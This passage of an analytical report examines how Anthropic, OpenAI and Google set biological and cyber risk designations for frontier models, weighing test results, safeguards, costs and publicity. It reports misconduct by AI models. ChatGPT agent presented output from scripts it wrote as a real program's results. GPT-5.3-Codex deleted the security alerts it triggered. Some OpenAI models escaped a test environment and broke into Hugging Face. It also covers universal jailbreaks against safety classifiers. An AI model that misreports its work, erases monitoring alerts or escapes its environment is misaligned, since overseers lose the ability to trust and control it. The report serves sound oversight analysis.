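At launch the classifiers covered only biological weapons, and Anthropic was still considering whether to extend them to other CBRN weapons. It designed them to block long, connected help with a weapon rather than single facts, and gave the chemical formula of the nerve agent sarin as an example of something it was not trying to block. Its main targets were universal jailbreaks, prompting methods that reliably defeat all of a system's defences and could let a user keep getting such help. Kaplan told Perrigo that some bioweapons might kill people without causing a pandemic, and that Anthropic was not trying to block every misuse of that kind.

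Anthropic had good reason to keep the protections narrow. Experts had told the company that making such weapons takes a long time and repeated assistance, so an isolated fact adds little, and a broad filter would obstruct many students and scientists. The narrow scope also limited what Anthropic promised with the designation, since the ASL-3 protections added no new barrier for a user who asked Opus 4 for help with a cyberattack.

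Anthropic expected people to get past the classifiers sometimes. It set up slower monitoring that reviews conversations afterwards, hired firms to watch public forums and black markets for jailbreaks, and planned to retrain the classifiers within days or weeks of finding a new one. It also paid outsiders to find jailbreaks through a bug bounty run with the security company HackerOne. The programme tested the classifiers on Sonnet 3.7 before the launch and then moved to Opus 4. By the time of the TIME interview, participants had found one universal jailbreak. Anthropic patched it and paid the finder $25,000. Organisations that do legitimate work with dangerous pathogens could apply for exemptions, provided they already had a relationship with Anthropic and passed its vetting.

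ASL-3's security measures protect the model's weights, since a thief could use them to run Claude without any classifiers. Anthropic said in its announcement that the protections included more than 100 security controls. Most followed ordinary good practice, such as allowing only approved software to run on employees' computers. Any employee who needed access to the weights had to use a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval, and the access expired after a set time.

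Anthropic considered its limits on outbound data more unusual. Model weights are large, so capping the rate at which data can leave secure systems slows theft, and unusual traffic can trigger a block before much of the data has been taken. The company called these limits preliminary and hoped eventually to set them low enough that even an attacker deep inside its network would find it very difficult to steal the weights unnoticed. It still considered itself vulnerable to attacks by nation states.

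### What the protections cost

Anthropic described the extra computing cost of the classifiers as "moderate" and accepted that they would sometimes block legitimate requests, though it expected this to affect a narrow range of users. The security programme was probably the larger expense. About 5.2% of the company's employees worked in security or related roles, near the bottom of the 5 to 10% range that the ASL-3 standard anticipated.

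Customers noticed little difference. Opus 4 cost the same as earlier Opus models, and Anthropic sold it to all its paying subscribers and through Amazon's and Google's cloud services from the first day. In February 2026, Anthropic wrote that it had put ASL-3 in place "at reasonable costs to the operation of the company". Anthropic meant this as evidence that the policy was workable, but the statement also shows that the designation was limited as a costly signal, because the company gave up staff time, computing power and some convenience but no large share of its market.

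A company that only wanted to advertise its model's capabilities would have had little reason to pay for controls that customers never see. But part of the security spending would have made commercial sense anyway, because a rival could profit from stolen weights. The classifiers are better evidence that Anthropic was sincere. They cost money on every request to Opus 4 and occasionally annoyed paying users, and their only commercial benefit was to Anthropic's reputation.

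### How loudly Anthropic announced it

Someone who read only the main launch post could easily have missed the designation. Anthropic opened the post by introducing "the world's best coding model", then described benchmark scores, praise from software companies, a customer's coding job that ran unattended for seven hours, and the notes that Opus 4 kept while playing Pokémon. The post referred to ASL-3 only once, in a clause near the end about testing and safety measures, without mentioning weapons or specifying which model the measures applied to.

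Anthropic put the explanation in a separate safety post, which opened with the policy and repeated that the company had not determined whether Opus 4 needed the protections. It also gave the story to TIME. In *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, Garrison Lovely (2025) noticed that TIME published the article too early, took it down and restored it around the time the models went on sale. Anthropic had therefore briefed TIME on the danger before the launch, though it left the danger out of its sales material.

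Kaplan was more dramatic in that interview than Anthropic was in the system card. He told Perrigo that someone could try to make a virus like the one behind COVID, or a deadlier flu, and that the company's modelling suggested "this might be possible". He added, "We're not claiming affirmatively we know for sure this model is risky". The trial supports this qualification better than the warning, because it measured written plans and all the planners made critical failures. Kaplan was describing a possibility that Anthropic could not rule out, but readers could easily conclude that Opus 4 can make a pandemic virus.

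News outlets led with different parts of the announcement. Axios' *Anthropic unveils the latest Claudes with claim to AI coding crown* (2025) put the safeguards well below the coding claims, and Fortune (2025) also opened with coding. The headline of The Decoder's *Anthropic releases Claude 4 with new safety measures targeting CBRN misuse* gave equal prominence to the release and the weapons safeguards. NBC DFW, a Texas broadcaster, reported Anthropic's caveat that it was acting as a precaution.

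Anthropic researcher Jan Leike came closest to using the designation as an advertisement, in a post on X quoted by Axios: "The model is so strong that we had to turn on additional safety mitigations". He left out the uncertainty and presented the safeguards as proof of the model's strength. Buyers would have learned little from this about the model's coding ability, which Anthropic was promoting, because the safety concern was biology. On SWE-bench, the software-engineering benchmark Anthropic featured in its launch post, Opus 4 scored 72.5% and Sonnet 4, which did not have the designation, scored 72.7%.

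Anthropic did not put the designation at the top of the launch post, as it would have if it had meant to use it to sell Opus 4 to software developers. That is fairly good evidence against the crudest marketing explanation, that AI companies announce danger mainly because it makes their products look powerful. The announcement may still have been marketing aimed at other audiences. An exclusive in TIME reaches politicians, investors and possible recruits, and Anthropic has always presented itself to them as the careful company.

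### The promises Anthropic had changed

Lovely's main complaint was that Anthropic had released a model under ASL-3 without defining ASL-4. In the first version of its policy, in September 2023, Anthropic had promised to "define ASL-4 by the time we reach ASL-3". Lovely argued that it had dropped this promise without drawing attention to the change. The main list of policy versions on Anthropic's website did not mention the removal, but a marked-up document linked from the same page did.

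An Anthropic spokesperson told Lovely that the 2023 policy was "outdated" because an October 2024 revision had turned the ASLs into increasingly strict sets of safeguards. After publication, the company added that its current policy did define the capability thresholds for ASL-4. Lovely replied that the original promise was more specific because it also covered "warning sign evaluations", tests meant to show that a model was approaching the threshold.

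Anthropic had a fair point about the thresholds, since it could not have ruled out ASL-4 for Opus 4 without some definition of what would require it, and it reported ASL-4 tests in both biology and AI research. But it had not worked out what ASL-4 would oblige it to do, and in February 2026 it conceded that it had intentionally left the later levels "largely undefined". A reader of Lovely's article wondered whether the company had technically kept its word, because it was only treating Opus 4 as if it had reached ASL-3. That defence is too convenient, because it would let a company postpone its next obligation for as long as it was unsure whether its model had reached the current level.

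The 14 May revision, which narrowed the list of attackers ASL-3 security had to withstand, is harder to excuse. The new wording left out any insider who has access, or can request temporary access, to the systems that process model weights. Anthropic calls this a "minor revision". A commenter raised the change under Lovely's article, and Lovely judged it a more significant retreat than the one he had reported.

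The importance of the change depends on how many employees have such access, which outsiders don't know. The exclusion matters even if every employee is honest, because criminals often get into a company by taking over an employee's account, and Anthropic still counted organised cybercriminals among the attackers it had to stop. Requiring a second person to approve access to the weights reduces this risk. Anthropic's defence was that theft of the weights adds little to the danger from amateur weapon-makers. This is plausible, since someone with only basic technical training is more likely to try jailbreaks than to break into a data centre, but it doesn't explain why Anthropic made the change when it did. The company may have been unable to meet the old standard by launch day, though nobody outside could check.

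The spokesperson also disputed that Anthropic could change its commitments whenever it liked, saying that the board must approve changes in consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which Anthropic set up to hold it accountable. Lovely replied that the trust was to appoint three of five directors by November 2024, according to earlier reporting by TIME, but that Anthropic's website still listed only four directors. Anthropic had not responded on this point when he published. Perrigo's broader criticism was that Anthropic alone judges whether it complies with its policy and risks only its reputation if it does not.

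These objections reduce the value of the designation as a commitment, because Anthropic revised the terms when they were about to apply. They do not make the designation look like a publicity exercise. They concern what Anthropic had promised to do about the danger, and a company that only wanted to look responsible would have been foolish to weaken its security wording the week before inviting journalists to examine it.

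### What ASL-3 meant once most flagships had it

Anthropic said in May 2025 that it would keep testing Opus 4 and might remove the protections if the model did not need them. Instead, it extended them to Claude Opus 4.1 in August 2025, Sonnet 4.5 in September, Opus 4.5 in November and Opus 4.6 in February 2026, all released under ASL-3. The small Haiku 4.5, released in October, stayed at ASL-2. The designation thus reached the mid-priced Sonnet line within four months of Anthropic clearing it in May. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy then replaced the old threshold with CB-1, which requires protections at least as strong. The ASLs now appear in an appendix of notes in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026).

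Anthropic never established whether Opus 4 had crossed the threshold. In its February 2026 review, it described a "zone of ambiguity" in biology. Its models now pass most of the tests it can run quickly, so it can no longer argue convincingly that the risk is low, but passing those tests does not show that the risk is high. It had supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were also ambiguous. More powerful models are on sale before such studies finish.

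Anthropic had hoped that crossing a threshold would help it persuade governments and other companies to act, but it admitted that its own uncertainty made a "weak external case" for action. If the designation was meant to alarm people, it worked poorly on the audience Anthropic most wanted to convince.

The designation was most informative on the day Anthropic launched Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 together, because it distinguished the two models. Once every new flagship carried it, buyers could no longer use it to identify an unusually capable model, or worried readers to judge whether the latest release was more dangerous than the last. Biologists can still use it to anticipate blocked requests, and security researchers to decide which defences to test. It also still separates the large Claude models from the small ones, at least judging by Haiku 4.5.

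The more informative judgement for the newest models is whether they have reached CB-2, the threshold for help with novel weapons. Anthropic reworded that threshold in May 2026, three months after introducing it, to better match the danger it had in mind. Anyone comparing its verdicts on two models therefore needs to check that it used the same wording for both.

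## ChatGPT agent and OpenAI's High biological designation, July 2025

On 17 July 2025, eight weeks after Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4, OpenAI gave its first High designation to ChatGPT agent, a product with no obvious connection to weapons. It combined Operator, an earlier tool that could click and type on websites, with deep research, which searched many sources and wrote up the results. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT agent* (2025) suggested asking it to buy the ingredients for a Japanese breakfast, or to analyse three competitors and make slides about them.

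OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent as High in biology and chemistry while admitting that it had no "definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. In the system card, OpenAI argued that its previous models were "already on the cusp" of High. Recent gains might each look minor, but several together could push a model over the threshold.

This argument avoids comparing each model only with the one before, a method that had made every step of the GPT-2 release look safe. But it cannot show which model crosses the threshold. If the steps are small and the starting point was already doubtful, OpenAI could have made the same designation one model earlier or later.

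### What the tests showed

OpenAI ran most of its biology tests on the unrestricted version of the model that it uses for such work.

| Test | Comparison | ChatGPT agent |
|---|---|---|
| Written questions on the five stages of creating a biological threat | o3 with browsing scored above 20% on every stage | Above 20% on every stage |
| 350 virology troubleshooting questions with text and images | Human average of 40%, which even the older GPT-4o beat | No higher than earlier models |
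| 108 questions on repairing a faulty laboratory protocol | Expert median of 42%; expert consensus of 54% | Best of the models tested, but below 42% |
| Practical knowledge that people rarely write down, multiple choice | 80th-percentile expert at 63%; expert consensus of 80% | Above 63%, not above 80% |
| Ten hard biology questions that depend on literature search | o3 averaged 1.5 correct | 4 correct |

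On the protocol test, the model reads a published procedure in which the testers have planted a serious error, along with a description of the failed result, and has to explain the fix. Nineteen scientists with doctorates and more than a year of laboratory work supplied the expert scores. ChatGPT agent's first place is less impressive than it sounds, because it still scored below the expert median. In April, OpenAI had reported that o3, its previous leading reasoning model, scored just over that median when it could browse the web. By July the company had done more to stop models finding answers online, and o3's score had dropped from 43%.

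SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, found the clearest gain. Eight of its staff tried the unrestricted model and found it about as good as o3 on most tasks, and better on those that required it to find and combine many sources. They chose the ten hard questions in the table because each answer depended on one publication, or a specific set of them, and because o3 usually got them wrong. Almost any other model will look better than o3 on questions chosen this way. There were also only ten questions, so if the agent tried each one once and was no better than o3, it would still have got four or more right about one time in twenty.

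SecureBio's other results were mixed. Like o3, the agent failed on 15 hard virology questions. It scored below o3 on two further sets, where it stopped running long searches and began answering after about 15 seconds, apparently because the product had changed during testing. When it could not install a protein-design program, it wrote substitute scripts and presented their output as the program's real results. But two virologists who spent about ten hours trying to get dangerous help from it found that it gave better citations, reached obscure papers and could handle background, experimental design and protocols in a single request. SecureBio thought its ability to retrieve and analyse many sources would be particularly useful to a malicious actor.

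OpenAI also considered the views of seven experts in biosafety and biosecurity, who each spent three to five hours with the unrestricted model. They gave it an average of about 7.7 out of 10 on the tasks they tried. They thought it approached a specialist's level when answering questions but did worse when carrying out tasks with software. In their view, it would mainly help graduate students and researchers from neighbouring fields who already had laboratory experience and judgement. They thought less experienced people, such as undergraduates who knew some biology, would still need practical skills, and that the model's wrong details could set back even a semi-experienced person by months. They did worry about a resourceful, persistent novice.

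This evidence fits the High threshold awkwardly, because the threshold concerns novices, whom OpenAI had described in June as people with "basic relevant training". A graduate student with laboratory experience has more training than that. OpenAI's experts had also identified a danger that a model could help specialists create or modify known threats. The company designed its protections against both dangers, but the High designation did not formally cover the second.

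OpenAI did test novices, though only with the product it was preparing to release, not the unrestricted model. Contractors with science or engineering backgrounds outside biology took one 60-minute quiz with ordinary web search and another with ChatGPT agent, on creating either anthrax or abrin, a plant toxin. The average score on abrin was 44.7% without the agent and 50.5% with it, and on anthrax it was 37.8% without and 36.9% with. OpenAI had designed the study to detect only a large effect, of 0.6 standard deviations, and the measured effects were well below that. The result is reassuring about the protected product but is weak evidence of what a novice could get from the model if the protections failed. None of OpenAI's listed capability tests measured that directly, which Anthropic's planning trial for Opus 4 had tried to do.

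### Why the designation began with this model

OpenAI had released o3 in April 2025 and judged that it did not reach High in any category. But it wrote in o3's system card that several tests indicated its models were on the cusp of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats, as it had already said of deep research. It expected models to cross the High threshold "in the near future". OpenAI acknowledged that o3 could help experts plan how to reproduce a known biological threat, but considered the risk limited because they already had the expertise.

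AI Lab Watch argued that OpenAI had not ruled out dangerous capabilities in o3 either. It noted that o3 had outperformed 94% of expert virologists on questions in their own specialties, and that OpenAI had never explained why such a model would not give meaningful uplift. The July results strengthen this objection, because the virology scores were flat and the protocol gain was small. ChatGPT agent's ability to combine many sources was a real difference, but it is hard to see how it could make the agent unsafe without High protections if o3 was safe without them.

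Anthropic's rule made doubt alone enough to require stronger protections, so a model on the cusp would probably have received them. OpenAI could decide case by case. It left o3 undesignated because nobody had shown that it crossed the High threshold, but later designated ChatGPT agent without such proof.

OpenAI's safeguards changed more between April and July than its test scores did. On 18 June it announced that it expected upcoming models to reach High and that it had already put early versions of its new protections on o3. OpenAI wrote that using them had helped it improve its technical systems and "work out the kinks" in human review. The same day, Axios' *OpenAI warns models with higher bioweapons risk are imminent* (2025) quoted Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as expecting "some of the successors of our o3" to reach the level. OpenAI was therefore preparing the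 public for the designation a month before it published any results for ChatGPT agent.

OpenAI had promised not to release a High model without sufficient protections, so it had a reason to judge o3 just short of the threshold until those protections were ready. There is no direct evidence that this influenced the decision, and a borderline model can reasonably be judged to fall short. Still, the date of the designation is probably better evidence of when OpenAI's protections were ready than of when its models became dangerous.

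The timing also counts against a simple marketing explanation. OpenAI could have designated o3 in April on much the same evidence, before Anthropic made its own designation. By July, Anthropic had already shown that a company could make such a designation and still sell the model as usual, so following it brought OpenAI less attention and less commercial risk.

### Safety that depends on the safeguards

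In April 2025, OpenAI wrote that its models' "own limitations" had so far given it confidence that they were safe to deploy. A model too weak to help someone build a weapon is safe even if its safeguards fail. Once OpenAI treated a model as High, it could no longer rely on that argument and had to show that its safeguards would work.

OpenAI's first protection was to train the model to refuse help with weapons and to give only general answers on subjects such as modifying a virus, which vaccine researchers and attackers might both ask about. Two automated monitors also ran on all of the agent's traffic. A fast classifier passed anything related to biology to a reasoning model, which decided whether the user could see it. Staff could also ban accounts and, in extreme cases, notify the police.

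OpenAI published some test results for each layer. Training alone produced safe responses to 88% of difficult prompts written by people with doctorates relevant to biosafety. The classifier caught 96% of biology-related content, and the second monitor caught 84% of the dangerous material in a deliberately hard test set.

That calculation is crude and could be wrong in either direction. A jailbreak that gets past the model may also get past the monitor, which would make the true figure worse. But the test prompts were far harder than normal traffic, and OpenAI assumed in its threat model that an attacker would need weeks or months of successful answers, during which reviewers might notice the account. Still, Heidecke had told Axios that even a success rate measured at "one in 100,000" would not be enough and that OpenAI needed "near perfection", and the published figures do not demonstrate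 anything close to that.

The UK AI Security Institute found seven universal attacks on ChatGPT agent over four rounds of testing, and OpenAI fixed all seven. OpenAI had let the institute read the monitor's reasoning and the text of the policy, which ordinary attackers could not see. It planned to give the institute the updated system for more testing but published no result for that version at launch. FAR.AI, a research organisation, spent 40 hours testing and found three partial weaknesses. It warned that the defences relied heavily on monitoring the model's reasoning and tool use, which could be a single point of failure, but considered the agent more resistant to biological jailbreaks than comparable models it had tested. OpenAI accepted that someone might discover a new universal jailbreak after launch and relied on a bug bounty, monitoring and quick repairs to limit the damage.

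Theft of the model's weights would bypass these safeguards. OpenAI described its security in one general paragraph that mentioned access controls, limits on outgoing data and monitoring. Anthropic had been much more specific about its ASL-3 controls in May. OpenAI's description gave outsiders less information for judging whether it met its own High security standard.

The safeguards that came with the designation used computing power and inconvenienced some users. OpenAI tuned the monitors to catch as much as possible, and about a third of what the second monitor flagged in the hard test set was acceptable. The testers with doctorates reported 25 cases in which the model was needlessly cautious. OpenAI was preparing a programme to give vetted customers in biodefence and the life sciences a less restricted version. It reported no delay to the launch, though, and Pro, Plus and Team subscribers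 received the agent on launch day or within a few days. Most of them wanted help with travel and spreadsheets and would never have triggered the biology filters. As a costly signal, the designation was about as strong as Anthropic's.

### How the uncertainty was worded

In the launch post, OpenAI placed the designation after the examples, the record benchmark scores and a long warning about web pages that could hijack the agent. Under the heading "Our strongest safety stack yet for biological risk", it repeated the system card's caveat about definitive evidence. The wording was accurate and clear, but the heading presented a possible danger as a safety feature, and OpenAI attributed the decision to "the model's increased capabilities". The passage could be read as advertising, although the benchmarks did far more to sell the product.

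Staff posts on social media were more emphatic. Boaz Barak, a member of OpenAI's technical staff, wrote that in 2024 models might have offered only what a search engine could find, but that this was no longer true and "the risk is very real". He added that OpenAI could not say for sure that this model would enable a novice to cause severe harm, but that releasing it without strong protections would have been "deeply irresponsible". These statements are compatible, but the one about a "very real" risk was much easier to quote alone. Keren Gu, a safety researcher at OpenAI, repeated the company's caveat.

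Both appeared in Fortune the next day. *OpenAI warns that its new ChatGPT Agent has the ability to aid dangerous bioweapon development* (Nolan, 2025) explained that High "means the model can provide meaningful assistance" to novices. This is what the threshold means, but OpenAI had not claimed that the model met it. Further down, the article included Barak's and Gu's qualifications and OpenAI's description of its approach as precautionary, but the stronger claim was in the headline, where most people would see it.

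The claim became stronger still as other outlets repeated it. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Classifies ChatGPT Agent as High Bio-Risk*, which quoted Barak via Fortune, said that testing "revealed it could assist non-experts in carrying out harmful actions", although OpenAI's only published test of novices had found no large effect. The article also changed the caveat. The original was that there was no proof the model could help someone cause severe harm, but the article said there was no direct evidence that it had already done so.

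Specialists were more careful. In *ChatGPT Agent Setting Industry Leading Example for Biosecurity Safeguards*, a post for the Nuclear Threat Initiative's biosecurity programme, Teran described a risk that the agent could help novices and praised OpenAI for acting without definitive evidence. She also asked two questions about the safeguards rather than the model's capability: how well they would resist jailbreaks and how fast OpenAI would detect an attacker.

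OpenAI repeated the designation three weeks later, on 7 August, in its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025). It treated the deeper reasoning model in the GPT-5 system as High in biology and chemistry, and again admitted, in almost the same words, that it lacked definitive evidence of the danger. OpenAI was presenting GPT-5 as a clear improvement on o3, but readers could not tell from the unchanged caveat whether that evidence had grown since July. The warning was becoming a standard condition of release for OpenAI's strongest models.

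### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

When OpenAI launched ChatGPT agent, a trial that could test the company's assumptions was already under way in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues published the results in February 2026 in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people with almost no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and ran 39 four-hour sessions between 26 June and 22 August 2025. They randomly assigned 77 people to use large language models (LLMs), the technology behind chatbots, as well as the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone.

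The participants used harmless materials to attempt five tasks that stand in for building a virus from its genetic sequence: measuring small volumes of liquid, growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA, producing a virus and measuring a quantity of RNA. Nobody taught them the methods or told them which materials to use. The AI group could choose among leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, including o3 and Claude Opus 4, with safety classifiers switched off. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

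The main measure Hong and colleagues chose in advance was how many people completed the three core tasks of cell culture, DNA assembly and virus production. Four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) did so, a difference too small to distinguish from chance.

The AI group did a little better on most other measures. In cell culture, 68.8% succeeded compared with 55.3% of the internet group, a difference just short of conventional statistical significance. The AI group also finished that task about six days sooner on average. Hong and colleagues divided the last four tasks into 22 steps, and for 21 of those steps, a larger share of the AI group got through. They also pooled the data from all five tasks in a statistical model that they chose after seeing how few people had finished. The model estimated that AI access made success on a typical task about 1.4 times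 as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62, which ranges from a moderate reduction to more than a doubling. The estimated probability that the effect was positive was 85.5%.

The trial could easily have missed a worrying effect on its main measure. Hong and colleagues had planned for completion rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it, and the experts and forecasters they surveyed had expected 12% and 27%. At the much lower rates they observed, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. It is therefore better evidence against a very large uplift than against a moderate one.

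It also gives reason to doubt the written tests behind the designation. Models had scored above the average human in virology troubleshooting, yet both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single model. The AI group's confidence in the models fell during the study, while the internet group became more convinced that AI would have helped. Models often gave the wrong DNA sequences and reagents for the assembly task, and novices may not have known enough to notice. People who used the models more did no better at cell culture. OpenAI's seven experts had partly predicted this, saying that inexperienced users would still need practical skills.

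The result gives some support to OpenAI's April decision on o3. The model was available from the first day, and a group using it and rival models without classifiers showed no dramatic gain. The trial is less direct evidence about the two models that OpenAI did designate, because participants could not use ChatGPT agent, and GPT-5 arrived only on 7 August, with about two weeks left. Hong and colleagues also supplied the materials and the laboratory, so the trial could not measure help with obtaining them, one of the areas in which SecureBio thought ChatGPT agent had improved. But supplying everything also made the exercise much easier than a real attempt.

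The average can also be a poor guide to the risk, because a would-be attacker might be more persistent than a paid volunteer and have longer than eight weeks, and severe harm would require only one success. Five people completed the core tasks without AI, which suggests that some novices are more capable than the average indicates. Hong and colleagues cautioned against treating their result as a worst-case estimate and expected it to become outdated as models and users improved.

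OpenAI had claimed only that it could not rule out meaningful help to novices, and the trial did not rule it out with confidence either. The null result therefore does not show that the designation was a mistake, though it does make the stronger versions of the claim in the press look wrong, at least for the models tested. A precautionary designation is almost impossible to refute this way, which is convenient for the company that makes it. Refuting it would require OpenAI to specify how much uplift counts as "meaningful", and it had given no figure. Anthropic had at least tried, by calling a multiple of up to 2.8 acceptable in its planning trial. The upper end of Hong and colleagues' interval is just below that, but the two figures are not directly comparable because Anthropic scored written plans rather than success in the laboratory.

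Staff from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind helped design and run the trial, and one of its three funders was the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by large AI developers. The funders advised on the design but did not control it, and an independent statistician assigned the groups. It is hard to say which result the industry would have preferred, because a finding of little uplift could suit a company that wanted fewer restrictions and embarrass one that had just announced a danger.

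A more decisive trial would be expensive because, by a rough calculation, it would need about 900 participants, six times as many, to have a 90% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds at completion rates this low. Two new flagship models, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, came out before even the smaller trial ended.

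## Designations that got little publicity, and launches that had none

In August 2025, two weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, Google reached a conclusion about biological weapons much like OpenAI's, but left it out of its launch post. OpenAI publicised its first cybersecurity designation, of GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026, but put it near the end of the launch post. If developers made dangerous-capability designations mainly to advertise, they would publicise every one they could, and rivals with similar models would make similar claims.

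### GPT-5.3-Codex

GPT-5.3-Codex writes software and operates a computer to carry out long tasks. OpenAI had judged its two predecessors, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and GPT-5.2-Codex, very capable in cybersecurity but below the High level. OpenAI wrote in the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) that it had no definitive evidence that the new model reached High, but could not rule it out.

OpenAI had studied past cyberattacks that caused severe harm and found that each required three skills: finding advanced exploits, automating an attack from start to finish, and working consistently enough to scale up or avoid discovery. It used one test for each skill, and GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to pass all three.

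| Test | Task | GPT-5.3-Codex | GPT-5.2-Codex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professional capture-the-flag | Break into practice systems to retrieve a hidden string | No material change in peak performance | Baseline |
| CVE-Bench | Find and exploit flaws in web applications, with no description of the flaw | 90% | 87% |
| Cyber Range | Carry out a whole attack on a simulated network | 12 of 15 scenarios | 8 of 15 scenarios |

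Nearly all the improvement came from the Cyber Range. The model counted as solving a scenario if it succeeded once in 16 attempts, and the simulated networks lacked the defences and monitoring of a hardened target. Scores also varied between releases. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had solved nine scenarios, one more than its successor. Solving four more scenarios is still a real gain, and some of the successes were striking. In one exercise, the model found a key in a log file and used it to delete the security alerts it had set off, which OpenAI had not intended to be possible.

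OpenAI said that GPT-5.2-Codex had missed High because it was not consistent enough. On CVE-Bench, which tests consistency, the two models were only three points apart, or about one of the 34 challenges OpenAI ran. The company also wrote that passing all three tests was necessary for High but not sufficient, which would mean the results justified only doubt about the model.

Outside testers reported mixed results. The security company Irregular found that GPT-5.3-Codex succeeded on 86% of its network attack challenges, compared with 68% for GPT-5.2-Codex. But GPT-5.2 Thinking, which OpenAI had not designated High, scored 100% on the same challenges and at least matched GPT-5.3-Codex in the two other categories, though it ran in different software. GPT-5.3-Codex solved none of Irregular's multi-stage scenarios. Irregular's *Model Evaluation* called the High designation a "conservative deployment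 posture". The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation was more impressed. Its testers used GPT-5.3-Codex to find previously unknown bugs in real software, and the model was still producing new results after tens of hours.

This is better evidence than OpenAI had for ChatGPT agent, because the model carried out attacks instead of only answering questions about them. As with ChatGPT agent, though, it is hard to say why this model crossed the line and the one before it did not.

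### What the designation cost

OpenAI trained GPT-5.3-Codex to refuse clearly harmful requests and added two monitors like those it had built for biology. Requests that the monitors flagged as risky could be rerouted to the less capable GPT-5.2. In *Cyber Safety*, its guide for developers, OpenAI predicted that this would affect a very small portion of traffic. Any logged-in user could use the model's advanced cyber abilities by default, but those who used them frequently had to prove their identity through a new programme for security professionals, described in OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026).

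The monitors were crude. On a deliberately difficult test set, the second one caught 88.8% of the model's risky responses, but only 24.1% of the responses it flagged were risky. Hired testers found six universal jailbreaks in 1,375 hours, and the UK AI Security Institute developed another in about ten hours. OpenAI had fixed such jailbreaks in ChatGPT agent before launch, but this time it decided that the six its testers had found were no reason to hold the model back, and promised to fix them later. It relied on such attacks being hard to find and on its chances of catching the accounts that used them.

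Paying ChatGPT subscribers could use the model in Codex from the first day. OpenAI held back access through the API, which other companies use to build its models into their own products, saying it was working to enable access safely. The delay postponed some sales, which makes this designation a slightly costlier signal than ChatGPT agent's.

### A designation near the end of the post

OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.3‑Codex* (2026) opened with coding records, then covered games the model had built, website design, office work, and the model's role in its own development. The designation came after all of this, under the heading "Securing the cyber frontier". There OpenAI said it "classified" the model as High, a firmer word than the system card's "treating", but repeated that it lacked definitive evidence.

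In the appendix to its launch post, OpenAI listed a score of 77.6% on capture-the-flag challenges, up from 67.4% for GPT-5.2-Codex, between benchmarks for office work and freelance programming. The post was presenting customers with an improvement in a skill that the system card treated as a danger. The card, written for readers concerned with safety, had reported no material change in peak performance on such challenges. Both statements may be true, because the card counted success over as many as 12 attempts and the post may have used a stricter measure.

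The launch post buried the designation, but Sam Altman and the press publicized it. Fortune (2026) quoted Altman's post on X, where he called GPT-5.3-Codex OpenAI's first model that "hits 'high' for cybersecurity" and left out the doubt expressed in the system card. Sherwood News also put the High rating in the headline of *OpenAI releases its answer to Claude Code*. OpenAI later applied the same protections to GPT-5.4 Thinking, its first general-purpose model with them.

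### The Midas Project's complaint

Five days after the launch, a watchdog called the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking its own framework (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). The framework called for safeguards against misalignment before large-scale internal use of a model rated High in cybersecurity, in case the model deceived its developers or sabotaged their work. The watchdog found no sign of these safeguards. California's SB 53 requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish, so a violation could cost OpenAI millions of dollars.

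OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied with the law. In a note added to the system card, the company had called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said it had meant to require these safeguards only when a model had both High cyber ability and long-range autonomy, the ability to operate independently for extended periods. OpenAI said GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown such autonomy, based on indirect tests and the judgement of its own experts.

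Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, answered that the criteria did not look ambiguous to him. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI should have clarified unclear rules before releasing the model. OpenAI monitored internal use of the model only after the fact, and had conceded in the system card that this would not be adequate for a formal report on safeguards against internal risks.

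The launch post also makes OpenAI's defence harder to accept. The company admitted that it had no robust test of long-range autonomy and used stand-ins, including Terminal-Bench, which measures how well a model works from a computer's command line. In the post, it celebrated a record on Terminal-Bench, 77.3% against 64.0% for GPT-5.2-Codex, and said that the model had improved two games "autonomously over millions of tokens". OpenAI may have meant something much stricter by autonomy in its defence, since a program that improves a game with occasional prompting may be unable to sabotage a laboratory unaided. Still, it promoted the model as autonomous while denying its autonomy where acknowledging it would have triggered a duty.

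California's attorney general would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. The dispute revived in July 2026, after OpenAI models escaped a test environment and broke into the AI company Hugging Face, reportedly working on their own for days. Nolan (2026), in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has...*, reported that Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, said those models clearly had long-range autonomy and asked where the safeguards were. The incident shows how soon the missing safeguards came to matter, but not that OpenAI was wrong in February, because the models were newer than GPT-5.3-Codex.

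The complaint is relevant to OpenAI's motives because it shows that a designation can have drawbacks for the company unrelated to computing power. If OpenAI had judged GPT-5.3-Codex to be just below High, as it had judged the previous model, the Midas Project would have had no broken promise to cite.

### Gemini 2.5 Deep Think

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework calls its capability thresholds critical capability levels. Google sets an alert threshold below each one to flag models that are approaching it. On 1 August 2025, Google released Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, a version of Gemini that explores many lines of reasoning at once. Google reported in its *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025) that the model had reached the alert threshold for CBRN weapons, but had not decided whether it had also reached the critical level, which concerns significant help to a poorly resourced attacker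 who wants to cause mass casualties.

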